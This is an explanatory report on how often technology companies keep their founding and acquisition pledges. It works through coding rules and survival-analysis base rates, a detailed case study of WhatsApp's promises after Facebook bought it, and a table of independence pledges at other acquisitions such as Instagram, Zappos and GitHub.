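# How often technology companies keep the pledges they make at founding and at acquisition, and what that predicts for AI labs

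## What counts as a kept pledge, and how a base rate is worked out

Technology companies often make public promises. For example, the founders of a messaging service might promise that it will never carry advertising, or a large buyer might promise that the start-up it has just bought will go on running itself. Most such promises have no legal force, yet people choose products and employers partly because of them. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have also made many promises. Many of these are too recent to judge by results, so the older record of other companies is the obvious guide.

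When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016, it undertook to double Arm's UK staff within five years. It did so, with the number passing 3,500 in 2021, but Arm cut some 700 UK jobs the following year, according to UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022). When Kraft, the American food company, took over Britain's Cadbury in 2010, it reportedly gave assurances about the future of the Somerdale factory, with no date attached, and then closed it (Thornton, *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*, 2016). Fortune (2016) put the loss at 400 British jobs.

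General impressions are a poor guide to whether pledges are usually kept. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that elected members try to keep their election promises. But *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) found that parties in government had at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. The researchers had to decide what to count before they could calculate that figure.

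### Pledges, reference classes and base rates

A pledge is a voluntary public statement by a company that it will or will not do something. A founding pledge dates from the setting-up of a company or project, or from its first years. An acquisition-time pledge comes from the buyer or the target when they announce a purchase or while they wait for approval. An independence pledge is an acquisition-time pledge that the acquired company will continue to run itself or keep its own policies.

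A statement counts as a pledge only if someone could later check whether it was kept. Thomson and colleagues accept soft wording such as "we support" if it commits the party to a specific action or outcome, and they reject firm wording that does not, such as a promise to show respect for families. The UK Takeover Code, which governs bids for British public companies, similarly requires binding promises like SoftBank's to be "specific and precise, readily understandable and capable of objective assessment" (quoted in Thornton). Company announcements seldom meet that standard throughout. WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, a March 2014 blog post about its sale to Facebook, includes the line "Our principles will not change", which is too vague to test. It also includes a statement that WhatsApp would continue to operate independently, which people can test if they first agree on what independence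 means.

Deciding which statements count as pledges may be harder than judging whether they were kept. When nine researchers marked up part of the same Canadian manifesto for Thomson and colleagues, each pair agreed, on average, on about 74 percent of the possible pledges. When seven researchers were given 40 pledges and judged whether each had been kept fully, partly or not at all, average agreement was 93 percent. The two figures were calculated differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two careful people will disagree about a company's record mainly because they started from different lists of pledges.

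A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which an outcome occurred over a stated period. The choice of class can change the base rate a lot. In the election data, the rate is 59 percent for all governing parties, 86 percent for British ones, which all governed alone with a majority, and 89 percent for pledges to leave something as it is.

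The 89 percent for that last class does not carry over easily to companies, even though "no advertising" and "continued independence" are also promises to leave things alone. An election pledge is tested over one term of government, whereas a company's "never" has no end date. Thomson and colleagues had expected a high figure because large governments change policy in small steps, but a new owner can rewrite a privacy policy in a day.

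### Five outcome codes

Every pledge gets one of five codes as of a cut-off date, the day on which the coder stops looking.

- *Kept*: on the cut-off date the company still honours the pledge in substance. Small lapses do not matter. PolitiFact's *The Obameter*, a tracker of Barack Obama's campaign promises, likewise counted a "largely fulfilled" promise as kept.
- *Amended*: the company has announced a narrower version, or withdrawn the pledge altogether, but has not yet done anything that the first version ruled out.
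- *Broken*: the company has acted contrary to the words, or has missed the date by which it said it would act.
- *Expired*: the pledge had a term, the term has run out, and the company complied until then.
- *Untested*: the situation that the pledge is about has not yet come up.

This report judges whether a pledge was kept by what the company did, even if it announced a change beforehand. A company that promised not to run advertisements and then runs them after a year's notice has broken its pledge, because the people who relied on the original wording did not get what it promised them. A more lenient coder would classify the same pledge as amended, and some disputes about how badly companies behave arise entirely from this choice between rules.

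An invented example makes the codes easier to follow. A photo-sharing app launches in 2016. A larger company buys it in 2020, announces in 2022 that free accounts may carry advertising, and runs the first advertisements in 2024. The buyer never touches users' contact lists. The codes depend on what the founders had said and on when somebody checks:

| Founders' wording in 2016 | End of 2018 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 |
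|---|---|---|---|
| "We will never carry advertising" | kept | amended | broken |
| "We will carry no advertising before 2022" | kept | expired | expired |
| "If we sell the company, the buyer will not get your contacts" | untested | kept | kept |
| "We care about a clean experience" | no pledge | no pledge | no pledge |

Users of the app see the same advertisements in 2024 whichever of these sentences they read in 2016. SoftBank's promise about jobs at Arm belongs in the second row. Corfield (2022), in *Arm cuts 40pc of jobs pledged in deal*, notes that the promise expired in 2021, so Arm's later job cuts did not break it. SoftBank had also promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge, and the court that approved the takeover read that promise literally. Thornton reports that Arm needed only a presence in Cambridge that it designated as its global headquarters, and did not have to hold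 board meetings there.

Coders can get this wrong by judging the result people hoped for instead of the pledge's wording. PolitiFact rated Obama's promise to work to "get an assault weapons ban reintroduced" in Congress as broken because no ban reached his desk. Media Matters objected in *PolitiFact’s “Trump-O-Meter” is an embarrassing encapsulation of the problem with modern media* that members had introduced such bans in both chambers. Media Matters is an advocacy group, but it is right on this point. When a company promises to "work towards" something, coders should check whether it made an effort to do so.

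The cut-off date has a large effect in real data too. *Tracking Biden's campaign promises, one year in* (Jacobson, 2022) listed 99 of President Joe Biden's promises, of which 16 were kept and none broken. Most of the others were "in the works" or "stalled", the label that PolitiFact prefers to "broken" so early in a term. Three years later, *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025) rated 33 of the same promises kept, 32 partly achieved and 34 broken. The cut-off date matters even more for a promise not to do something, because a company never finishes keeping it.

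### Why a bare share misleads

Suppose someone reports that companies kept 80 percent of a set of pledges. That number can be wrong in several ways even if every pledge is coded correctly.

Some of the pledges may be recent. A two-year-old pledge that still stands could be broken before its tenth year, so it should not be counted the same as one kept for ten years. This problem is called right-censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it with cancer patients who have not relapsed by the time a study closes, so any later relapse goes unrecorded. Leaving out the recent pledges that still stand would make pledges seem shorter-lived than they are, because the broken ones would stay in the count. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) tests this approach on simulated data with a true median survival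 time of 25. Dropping the unfinished cases gave an estimate of 22, while the standard method for censored data gave 25.1.

Closures also affect the base rate. Suppose ten start-ups promise to carry no advertising and then find buyers. The buyers shut down four of the products before any advertisement has run, and two of the other six later run advertisements. A researcher who looks only at products still running finds two broken pledges in six. The right figure is two in ten, because the four closed products can no longer run advertisements. If the promise had been to keep the product running, the four closures would themselves be breaches. Medical statisticians know this problem well. In a set of transplant patients that Alligon and colleagues discuss, the estimated chance of relapse within five years was 51.5 percent when the analysts treated patients who had died as if they could still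 relapse, and 31.6 percent when they did not.

A base rate also depends on how we count pledges that companies stop mentioning. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 had met their target, 88 had failed, and 320 had stopped reporting on it. The success rate is 88 percent if the silent firms are excluded and 61 percent if they are counted as failures. The true rate is probably in between, since some firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Among the silent firms whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from the firms' own emissions data, 63 percent had missed their target. If that held for all 320, the overall success rate would be about 72 percent.

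The way cases are found also affects the base rate. A list drawn from memory will include too many scandals, because people remember a broken promise more easily than ten years of quiet compliance. A list copied from companies' current websites leans the other way, since it omits every pledge that a company has taken down. News coverage can also tilt towards success. In the emissions data, the media covered 48 of the firms that met their targets and only 3 of the 88 that failed, so a researcher who relied on news stories would have put the success rate at 94 percent. Part of the reason is that firms publicise their successes. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome, all for targets they had met. The remedy is to decide which cases to include before looking at any outcome, for instance by taking every acquisition above a certain price in certain years.

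Finally, the base rate depends on whether we count companies or pledges. If three companies make five pledges each and each breaks one, every company has broken a pledge, but 80 percent of the pledges were kept. The rate per pledge is more useful for predicting whether a particular pledge will be kept. However, fifteen pledges from three companies are much weaker evidence than fifteen from fifteen companies, because one change of owner or strategy can lead a company to break several at once.

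### The survival formula

An annual exit rate gets around right-censoring. It is the share of pledges standing on 1 January that were broken or amended by 31 December. A pledge that expires leaves the count when its term ends, but does not count as broken or amended. Untested pledges are best reported separately, because surviving years in which nothing could have gone wrong is weak evidence of how firm a pledge is.

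If the exit rate is the same every year, call it *h*, then a share 1 − *h* of the pledges gets through the first year, the same share of those gets through the second, and after *t* years the share still standing is

(1 − *h*)^*t*

An exit rate of 5 percent sounds small, but it leaves 77 percent of pledges after five years and 60 percent after ten.

| Exit rate per year | Standing after 5 years | Standing after 10 years |
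|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

The formula can also convert the share of pledges that survived into a yearly exit rate, which makes studies of different lengths comparable. If three quarters of a set of pledges survived five years, the exit rate was about 5.6 percent a year.

When pledges have different ages, each year's survival rate comes from the pledges observed that year. Multiplying these rates gives the overall survival rate. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard one in medicine. If one of ten pledges breaks in its first year, the first-year survival rate is 90 percent. Suppose four of the nine survivors are only a year old, so they have no second-year record, and one of the other five breaks in its second year. The two-year survival rate is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Counting the four young pledges as kept would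 give 80 percent, and dropping them would give 67 percent.

The method assumes, as Clark and colleagues explain, that cases that drop out of sight are no more likely to fail than cases that stay in view. Corporate records can violate this assumption. In the emissions study, firms that went silent had more often been behind schedule in earlier years.

The formula also assumes a constant exit rate, which is doubtful. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) pointed out in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that in any mixed population the members at highest risk tend to leave first. If half of a set of pledges is flimsy, with an exit rate of 20 percent a year, and half is solid, with a rate of 2 percent, the combined rate falls from 11 percent in the first year to about 4 percent in the eleventh, although no single pledge has become safer. Projecting the first-year rate forward would give a ten-year survival of 31 percent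 instead of the true 46 percent. Dated promises depart from the formula in the other direction, because the risk may be close to zero until the term ends and jump the day after. The formula is therefore best used for rough conversion between periods, and actual yearly figures are preferable wherever a source has them.

The available evidence seldom supplies such figures. Detailed case histories such as WhatsApp's give a promise's exact words and the reasons it was not kept, but no frequency. Sets of cases chosen by a fixed rule and large statistical samples do give frequencies, though often for something close to a broken promise, such as the closure of a product. Regulators' records cover promises that were already precise and enforceable. Registers of certified B Corps, companies that the nonprofit B Lab certifies on social and environmental standards, come closest to a true yearly exit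 rate, but for a certificate rather than a promise in the company's own words.

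## WhatsApp's promises before and after Facebook bought it

Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched the messaging app WhatsApp in 2009 and sold it to Facebook (now Meta) in 2014. They made their promises in writing, and regulators in the United States, Europe and India later examined whether the companies had kept some of them. Few other cases allow such a close comparison between a company's promises and its later conduct.

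### The promises

In November 2009 Koum wrote on the company blog that WhatsApp would "not ever sell your personal information to anyone". In a better-known post of 18 June 2012, "Why We Don't Sell Ads", he wrote that engineers at companies that sell advertising spend much of their time collecting and sorting personal data, whereas at WhatsApp "Your data isn't even in the picture." Both passages appear in *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and campaign group, filed jointly with another group. According to Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014), people who had just downloaded the app saw a link to the 2012 post. New users therefore had good reason to think they were joining a service without advertising,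 which cost a dollar a year after a free first year.

When advertisements reached WhatsApp in 2025, the blogger John Gruber quoted a passage from the 2012 post alongside the news (Gruber 2025). That post explains why WhatsApp did not sell advertising, and the passages people usually quote from it are in the present tense. Koum made a firmer commitment at the time of the sale, telling users on 19 February 2014 that "nothing" would change for them. WhatsApp would "remain autonomous and operate independently", and they could "still count on absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". NDTV reprinted the announcement at the time. Five days later the press quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as saying that Facebook was "not going to change plans around WhatsApp and the way it uses user data".

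Users still worried about their data, and Koum replied on 17 March in the post "Setting the record straight". He wrote that WhatsApp had never collected users' birthdays, home addresses, workplaces, likes or GPS locations, among other data, and that "we really have no plans to change that". He said private communication mattered to him because he had grown up in the Soviet Union, where his mother would often tell callers that a subject was not fit for the phone.

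In its privacy policy of July 2012, WhatsApp said it would not use people's phone numbers for marketing, or share them with other companies for marketing, "without your consent". Koum's list did not include phone numbers, because every WhatsApp account is tied to one. WhatsApp also said in the policy that it did not copy, keep or archive messages once it had delivered them.

Taken together, these texts contain five promises that need separate treatment:

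- WhatsApp will carry no advertising.
- It will collect very little data.
- It will not change how it uses that data, which rules out passing it to Facebook for advertising.
- It will run itself.
- Messages will stay private.

### What happened to the data

In March 2014, EPIC and its partner complained about the purchase to the American consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They argued that Facebook would bring WhatsApp's users into its advertising business. On 10 April Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies. In the letter, which EPIC reproduces, she called their statements "clear promises to consumers" that would still bind them after the sale. She warned that if WhatsApp failed to keep these promises, both companies could be breaking the law against unfair and deceptive practices and breaching an existing order against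 Facebook, which carried penalties of up to $16,000 per violation. When the FTC published the letter, it noted that the order came from a 2011 settlement of charges that Facebook had deceived people by not keeping its privacy promises.

The letter was less strict than it sounds. Rich stated in a footnote that the views were her own and not necessarily the Commission's. She wrote that the companies had to get users' "affirmative consent" before using data WhatsApp had already collected in a way that broke its promises. For data collected later, she only recommended an opt-out, or at least a clear reminder that people could leave.

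Facebook told the European Commission, which was also reviewing the deal, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. It said this when it notified the Commission of the deal in August 2014 and again in September, in reply to a written question. The Commission approved the purchase on 3 October, and the companies completed it three days later.

WhatsApp changed its privacy policy on 25 August 2016, less than two years after the sale closed, and announced that it would give Facebook each user's phone number and the time they last used the app. Facebook could use this information to suggest friends and show people "more relevant ads" on its own service. Existing users had 30 days to opt out. To do so while accepting the new terms, they had to open a second screen and untick a box. The Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out that the first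 screen did not mention the transfer. Opting out did not stop the data from going to Facebook for other purposes, such as fighting spam.

EPIC argued that this was the reverse of what Rich had required, because a pre-ticked box is not affirmative consent. WhatsApp's possible defence was that its old policy had ruled out marketing use only "without your consent", and the companies could say that people who left the box ticked had consented. That defence is weak because the box was on a screen that many users never opened. It also doesn't apply to Zuckerberg's assurance, which the August 2016 change contradicted. He had said that the way WhatsApp used data would not change, and he had made no exception for consent.

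The FTC did not carry out Rich's threat over the new policy. EPIC's *In re*, a running log of the dispute, records that the agency reached a new settlement with Facebook in July 2019. EPIC challenged the settlement in court, partly because it did not address the use of WhatsApp data.

The European Commission did act, although on different grounds. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about the takeover, having found that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). Facebook admitted that its information had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent, according to the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*.

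The Commission imposed this fine for a false statement about what was technically possible, though people often cite it as a penalty for WhatsApp's broken promise. The Commission expressly said that its decision was unrelated to any privacy or consumer protection issues that the 2016 policy might raise. It also let the purchase stand, because in 2014 it had already considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. It had also concluded then that putting advertising on WhatsApp would not harm competition. The officials had therefore cleared the deal without relying on the promises that WhatsApp's users trusted.

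### The 2021 policy and the Indian case

In January 2021 WhatsApp issued a new policy, this time with no opt-out, and people who refused the terms risked losing the service. Many users moved to rivals Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp moved the deadline from February to May and stated that the update "does not expand our ability to share data with Facebook". The statement was meant to reassure people, but it also shows how much sharing the 2016 policy already allowed. At the end of May, after protests from campaign groups, WhatsApp dropped its threat to penalise users who had not accepted. In September Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for not being open with people about how it processed their data, including data that passed between WhatsApp and other Facebook companies.

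Bhargava and Kaushik (2026), in *WhatsApp privacy case shows consent is meaningless in a monopoly*, point out that users in India and elsewhere had to accept the new data-sharing terms, while users in the European Union and the United Kingdom did not. They conclude that WhatsApp applied stricter standards where the law demanded them. If they are right, European users were treated better because of data protection law, since Koum had made the same promises to everyone.

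The longest legal fight has been in India, where WhatsApp has an estimated 853 million users. The Competition Commission of India opened an investigation in March 2021. WhatsApp argued that the matter fell under privacy law, and the Delhi High Court twice disagreed. In November 2024 the regulator found that WhatsApp had abused its dominant position by giving users a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. It fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million) and banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing data with Meta for advertising. It also ordered that users be allowed to opt out of any sharing that wasn't necessary to provide the service.

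Meta appealed. On 4 November 2025, according to BestMediaInfo, the appeal tribunal upheld the fine but struck down the five-year ban. The Indian Express reports that the tribunal considered a ban unnecessary once users had a real choice that they could later reverse. The tribunal also rejected the finding that Meta had used its strength in messaging to protect its advertising business. The regulator asked whether the ruling exempted advertising from the consent rules, and in December the tribunal confirmed that the rules covered it. WhatsApp got three months to comply.

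Both sides then appealed to the Supreme Court. The regulator wants its ban restored, while Meta and WhatsApp argue that the fine is invalid now that part of the case against them has been overturned. On 3 February 2026 the Court admitted Meta's appeals and recorded that the money had been deposited (Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court admitted appeals by Meta Platforms against Competition Commission penalty*). The same day, the judges told the companies they could not play with citizens' right to privacy, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court defers hearing on Meta, WhatsApp pleas against CCI Penalty* (2026).

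At the next full hearing, on 23 February, WhatsApp withdrew its request to suspend the tribunal's directions and agreed to follow them, while the Court kept the main appeal open. WhatsApp promised in an affidavit to comply by 16 March. Novruz (2026), in *WhatsApp's privacy policy faces legal challenge in India*, reports that Indian users could then refuse to share data with Meta for advertising and still keep the app. WhatsApp also claimed in the affidavit that it shares no data for advertising unless people choose certain optional features. Bhargava and Kaushik, writing in mid-March, report another warning from the Court that Meta should stop sharing data or risk having its appeal dismissed.

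In 2014, WhatsApp promised that users would not need an opt-out. In 2016, it gave one to its existing users. Indian users have now gained something close to that opt-out through five years of litigation, although theirs should be permanent and easier to find.

The European, Irish and Indian fines total a little over $410 million at the exchange rates of the time, or just under 2 percent of the $22 billion Facebook eventually paid for WhatsApp. Regulators imposed them for misleading officials, failing to inform users and abusing a dominant position, not for breaking a promise.

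### What happened to the advertising promise

The advertising promise lasted much longer. The founders had some reason to trust it in 2014, because Facebook had assured them that WhatsApp could stay free of advertising. Their investor Jim Goetz of Sequoia Capital made the assurance public in a blog post, which *Facebook to acquire mobile messaging service WhatsApp* (Hempel, 2014) summarises. Koum also received a seat on Facebook's board, which Hempel thought would probably help him hold Facebook to the assurance.

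Hempel's figures also show why Facebook might come to regret it. The announced price was $19 billion, including $3 billion in restricted stock for WhatsApp's founders and employees, and the app had 450 million active users. That is about $42 per user, which would have taken four decades to recover at a dollar a year. In January 2016, WhatsApp dropped the fee, saying that collecting a dollar from so many people, many of whom had no bank card, was too difficult (Fortune (2016)). The fee had been the founders' alternative to advertising. Seven months later, WhatsApp introduced the new data policy, which it presented as part of a plan to let businesses contact people through the app.

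The founders and Facebook's managers disagreed about how WhatsApp should make money. *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a long battle over advertising and pressure to share more data. Acton suggested charging users only for messages beyond a free allowance. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, rejected the idea, saying it would not scale. Acton told Forbes that he had challenged her on this, and that she meant it would not make as much money. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018.

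Acton also told Forbes about a clause in the founders' contract. The founders would receive their Facebook shares in stages over four years if they stayed, but they could claim all the remaining shares at once if Facebook started to make money from WhatsApp without their consent. When Acton tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such plans and had not yet put them into effect. He decided not to fight and left about a year before his last shares were due, giving up some $850 million.

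This is Acton's account of a private contract, so it needs some caution. Still, it shows how little backed the public promise. The clause gave money to the founders, but nothing to users, if Facebook went ahead. Facebook could also plan a change for years without triggering the clause, which applied only once it made the change. The codes *amended* and *broken* differ in the same way. Both founders had left by the time the first advertisement ran.

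Facebook planned to put ads in Status, a feature for photos and videos that disappear after a while, and Acton complained that this broke a social compact with users. Facebook dropped the plan in January 2020 under growing criticism, as EPIC reported, and the promise stood for another five years.

On 16 June 2025 Meta announced that advertisements would appear in Status after all. The ads run in the Updates tab, which is separate from people's conversations and which Meta said had 1.5 billion users a day. Businesses can also pay to promote their channels, which are feeds that users choose to follow, in that tab.

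#### Whether this broke the promise

Meta says the advertisements do not interrupt anyone's chats. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that for people who only send personal messages to friends and family, "nothing changes". Koum's 2014 wording gives this some support, since he promised no ads "interrupting your communication", and an ad in a separate tab does not interrupt a conversation.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler is unconvinced. He accepts that it is debatable whether Meta is breaching an actual agreement, but thinks it is "absolutely shattering the spirit of the early company". He also expects the advertising to spread, because such changes go "only in the direction of more ads" (Siegler). His first point does not affect the code, which depends on the wording of the promises rather than their spirit. His second is a forecast, so it does not show whether Meta has broken its word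 so far.

The pledge's wording counts against Meta's reading, though. In February 2014 no part of WhatsApp carried advertising, and Koum told users that nothing would change and that they could "still" count on there being no ads. A reader at the time would have taken this to mean that WhatsApp would stay as it was, and would be unlikely to have guessed that the pledge covered only some screens. Posting a photo to one's friends is also a form of communication. The pledge is therefore better coded as *broken*, after eleven years and four months, although a careful coder could adopt Meta's reading.

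*WhatsApp's 'no ads' promise couldn't have lasted too long*, by the columnist Parmy Olson (2025), argues that the promise was never realistic and that the founders should have expected Meta to make money from WhatsApp's audience. The price per user and the loss of the fee both support this view, but it is easier to hold in hindsight. Facebook relied on advertising revenue throughout, yet it kept ads out of WhatsApp for more than a decade, including seven years after Koum left. It also had at least one other way to make money from the app, which was to charge businesses to reach customers. Someone who predicted in 2014 that the promise would fail would have been right, but would have had trouble saying whether it would last two years or twenty. Even if the promise was always going to fail, that does not change its code and only suggests that users should have given it less weight.

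### The five promises coded

The table gives the result for each promise as of October 2026, counting from the sale announcements of February and March 2014. The last column shows the result a coder would enter if they gave the company the benefit of every reasonable doubt.

| Promise | Code | Time until broken | Most lenient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | broken, June 2025 | 11 years 4 months | kept |
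| No change in the use of data | broken, August 2016 | 2 years 6 months | broken |
| Collecting very little data | no pledge | – | no pledge |
| Independent operation | broken by 2017 | about 3 years | kept |
| Private messages | kept | – | kept |

The promise about collecting little data is not coded because Koum wrote only that WhatsApp had "no plans" to collect more. A company can say that truthfully and change its plans soon afterward. Many readers probably took it as a commitment, though, especially since the same post called speculation to the contrary irresponsible.

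The promise of independence is the hardest to judge, because neither company defined it. WhatsApp is still independent in the sense of being a separate app with its own name. But Koum had written "autonomous" as well as "independently", and Zuckerberg had said that WhatsApp would operate "completely autonomously". Those words better fit a promise that WhatsApp's own managers would decide how the service makes money. Facebook had ended that kind of independence by the time Sandberg rejected Acton's proposal. The date is approximate, because the public accounts do not show when Facebook first overruled the founders on something important. In January 2019 the New York Times reported that Facebook planned to integrate WhatsApp with its other messaging services, Messenger and Instagram, which would have made WhatsApp less independent even as a separate app.

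The promise of private messages has survived best. In 2016, under Facebook's ownership, WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. This gave users stronger protection than Koum had offered in 2014. WhatsApp recommitted to encryption during the 2021 row and repeated to the Indian court in 2026 that personal messages remain encrypted. Bhargava and Kaushik, who are severe critics, focus their complaint on information other than the messages' content, such as who uses the app and how often. Chats have also stayed free of advertising. Taken literally, Koum's 2009 promise never to sell personal information has held too. None of the complaints and rulings described here accuses WhatsApp of selling it, and passing it to the company's owner is not a sale.

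### Why one case gives no rate

WhatsApp's history is mainly useful for showing how companies come to break promises. The company dropped its original source of income before it changed how it used data. It made that change by updating its terms, with a default that suited its owner. The people who cared most about the promises could object but not refuse, and they eventually left. Regulators acted later and enforced other rules rather than the promises. Each of these steps could happen at another company, so each is worth looking for. WhatsApp's encryption may have lasted because it costs Meta little advertising revenue and because security researchers would soon notice if it disappeared, but one example isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

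We also can't tell from this case how much the sale itself mattered. An independent WhatsApp with a billion users and a fee that was hard to collect might have turned to advertising on its own, perhaps sooner than 2025. Since we can't observe what would have happened, the only substitute is to look at companies that made similar promises and kept the same owners.

Using the case to estimate how often companies keep their promises is worse. Of the four coded promises in the table, one was kept under the main coding and three under the lenient one. All four also had the same buyer, and disputes about revenue drove at least three of the outcomes, so they count for little more than one observation.

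We can infer very little about a rate from one observation. If 90 percent of all companies with such promises broke at least one, a company picked at random would probably have a broken promise, but we would still find one a tenth of the time if only 10 percent did. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for one broken promise in one case runs from 2.5 percent to 100 percent, so it excludes only rates below 2.5 percent.

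Even that interval is too generous, because WhatsApp is not a randomly chosen case. It is famous partly because its owner broke the promises and its founders left over them. Yet anyone who checked the advertising promise at the start of 2025 would have found it intact after almost eleven years, and might have cited WhatsApp as an example of a buyer keeping its word.

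## Independence pledges at other technology acquisitions

Estimating how often companies keep promises like WhatsApp's requires collecting other acquisitions with similar promises, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they were kept.

### Choosing the cases

A deal qualifies here if it meets three conditions:

- The companies announced it between 2005 and 2021, at a price of at least $500 million.
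- The target made software or devices, or ran an online service.
- The buyer or the target publicly promised, around the time of the sale, that the company would go on running itself or would keep a particular policy.

The sample includes one promise per deal, so that a founder who made several does not count more than once. It excludes promises that buyers made to a regulator or wrote into a contract, as in the sales of Fitbit, MySQL and Ben & Jerry's, because someone could enforce them.

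An independence pledge counts as kept for as long as the acquired company's own managers decide how the product develops and how it earns money. This period is measured from the day the acquisition is announced.

The rule misses some cases because nobody keeps a register of such promises, so the search still favours companies that journalists wrote about. Google's purchases of YouTube, the thermostat maker Nest and the navigation app Waze also came with similar assurances, and a full census would find more. A pledge coded as kept is also weaker evidence than one coded as broken, because outsiders notice when a buyer dismisses a chief executive or rewrites a policy but seldom see who settles an ordinary disagreement about the product.

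| Buyer and target | Announced | Promise | At 5 years | At 10 years | First breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, DoubleClick | April 2007 | No combining of browsing records with names unless people opt in | kept | broken | June 2016 |
| Amazon, Zappos | July 2009 | Zappos will run itself as before | kept | kept | – |
| Facebook, Instagram | April 2012 | Instagram will grow independently | kept | broken | September 2018 |
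| Yahoo, Tumblr | May 2013 | Separate business under its founder | broken | broken | by 2017 |
| Facebook, WhatsApp | February 2014 | Independent operation | broken | broken | by 2017 |
| Facebook, Oculus | March 2014 | No Facebook account needed | kept | broken | October 2020 |
| Amazon, Twitch | August 2014 | Twitch will keep its independence | kept | kept | – |
| Microsoft, LinkedIn | June 2016 | LinkedIn will keep its independence | kept | kept | – |
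| Microsoft, GitHub | June 2018 | GitHub will operate independently | kept | not yet due | August 2025 |
| IBM, Red Hat | October 2018 | Red Hat will stay a distinct, neutral unit | kept | not yet due | – |

Eight of the ten promises were still unbroken after five years. Of the eight promises from deals at least ten years old, three (38 percent) were unbroken at the ten-year mark. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the same, although it also includes GitHub's breach and Red Hat's survival so far.

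Companies broke about 4 percent of the surviving promises a year over the first five years and 14 percent a year over the next five. If the early rate had continued, 64 percent of the promises would have lasted ten years. The rise is surprising because weak promises usually fail first, but there were only two breaches in the first period and four in the second, so chance could easily explain it. Even so, a five-year record like this one doesn't justify assuming that the riskiest years have passed.

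### The shorter cases

DoubleClick placed advertisements on other companies' websites and recorded which pages people visited. The case fits the rule only loosely, because the checkable wording comes from the privacy policy Google used after the purchase. That policy said Google would not combine DoubleClick's records with information identifying a person without that person's "opt-in consent". Google deleted the sentence in June 2016. In October, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Google now combined the data by default for new accounts and asked existing users to agree. Google replied that it had designed the old system before smartphones, when people did not move between several devices, and that the change was optional. That answer is fair for existing users, who could choose, but for new users Google had turned an opt-in into an opt-out, much as WhatsApp had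 done with its pre-ticked box.

Zappos, an online shoe shop, is the clearest success. Its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, told employees in 2009 that they would go on running the company as they always had, and he led it for another eleven years. While there, he replaced conventional management with self-organising teams, which Amazon had not done anywhere else. A closely controlled subsidiary could hardly have tried this. Hsieh retired in August 2020, a year after the ten-year mark, so the code does not cover what followed.

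When Mark Zuckerberg announced the purchase of Instagram, he committed to building and growing it "independently". The promise did not cover data, and Instagram began sharing users' data with Facebook several months after the sale (Newman, 2014, *7 Promises Oculus Made After Getting Bought by Facebook*). The founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, still ran the app in 2017, but they resigned in September 2018 after reported disagreements with Zuckerberg about how much freedom they had. A Facebook executive took over, and Facebook later added its own name to the app and connected Instagram's messages to Messenger. In his defence, Zuckerberg said Instagram had grown more than twice as fast with Facebook's infrastructure as it would have alone, which may be true but does not address the promise about who would run the company.

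When Yahoo bought the blogging service Tumblr in 2013, its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, promised "not to screw it up", which is too vague to code as kept or broken. She also said that Tumblr would operate as a separate business and that its founder, David Karp, would remain chief executive, which is easy to check. Yahoo reportedly merged Tumblr's advertising sales team into its own for a time, wrote off most of the purchase price in 2016, and sold its main business to the telephone company Verizon in 2017. Verizon put Tumblr in a division with Yahoo's other sites, and Karp left at the end of that year. Verizon had never made the promise, but that didn't help the people who relied on it, so the pledge is coded as broken. It's still a different kind of failure from a buyer changing its mind.

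Red Hat sells support for open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. IBM said in 2018 that Red Hat would be a "distinct unit" and would keep its independence and neutrality. Five years after the acquisition, Red Hat still had its own chief executive, but IBM had taken over its data-storage products. IBM also reportedly moved Red Hat's finance, legal and personnel staff into the parent company at the start of 2026. Programmers have complained more about Red Hat's 2020 announcement that it would end CentOS, a free copy of its main product, and its 2023 decision to limit public access to that product's source code. Red Hat argued that firms which merely rebuilt its code contributed nothing in return, and it maintained that both decisions were its own. If so, they did not break the independence pledge, because an independent company is free to make unpopular choices.

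Amazon kept a separate chief executive at Twitch, a site for watching people play video games, for the whole ten years. LinkedIn also still has its own chief executive, Dan Shapero, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT’s LinkedIn Chief Ryan Roslansky To Exit As AI Leadership Shake-Up Continues*.

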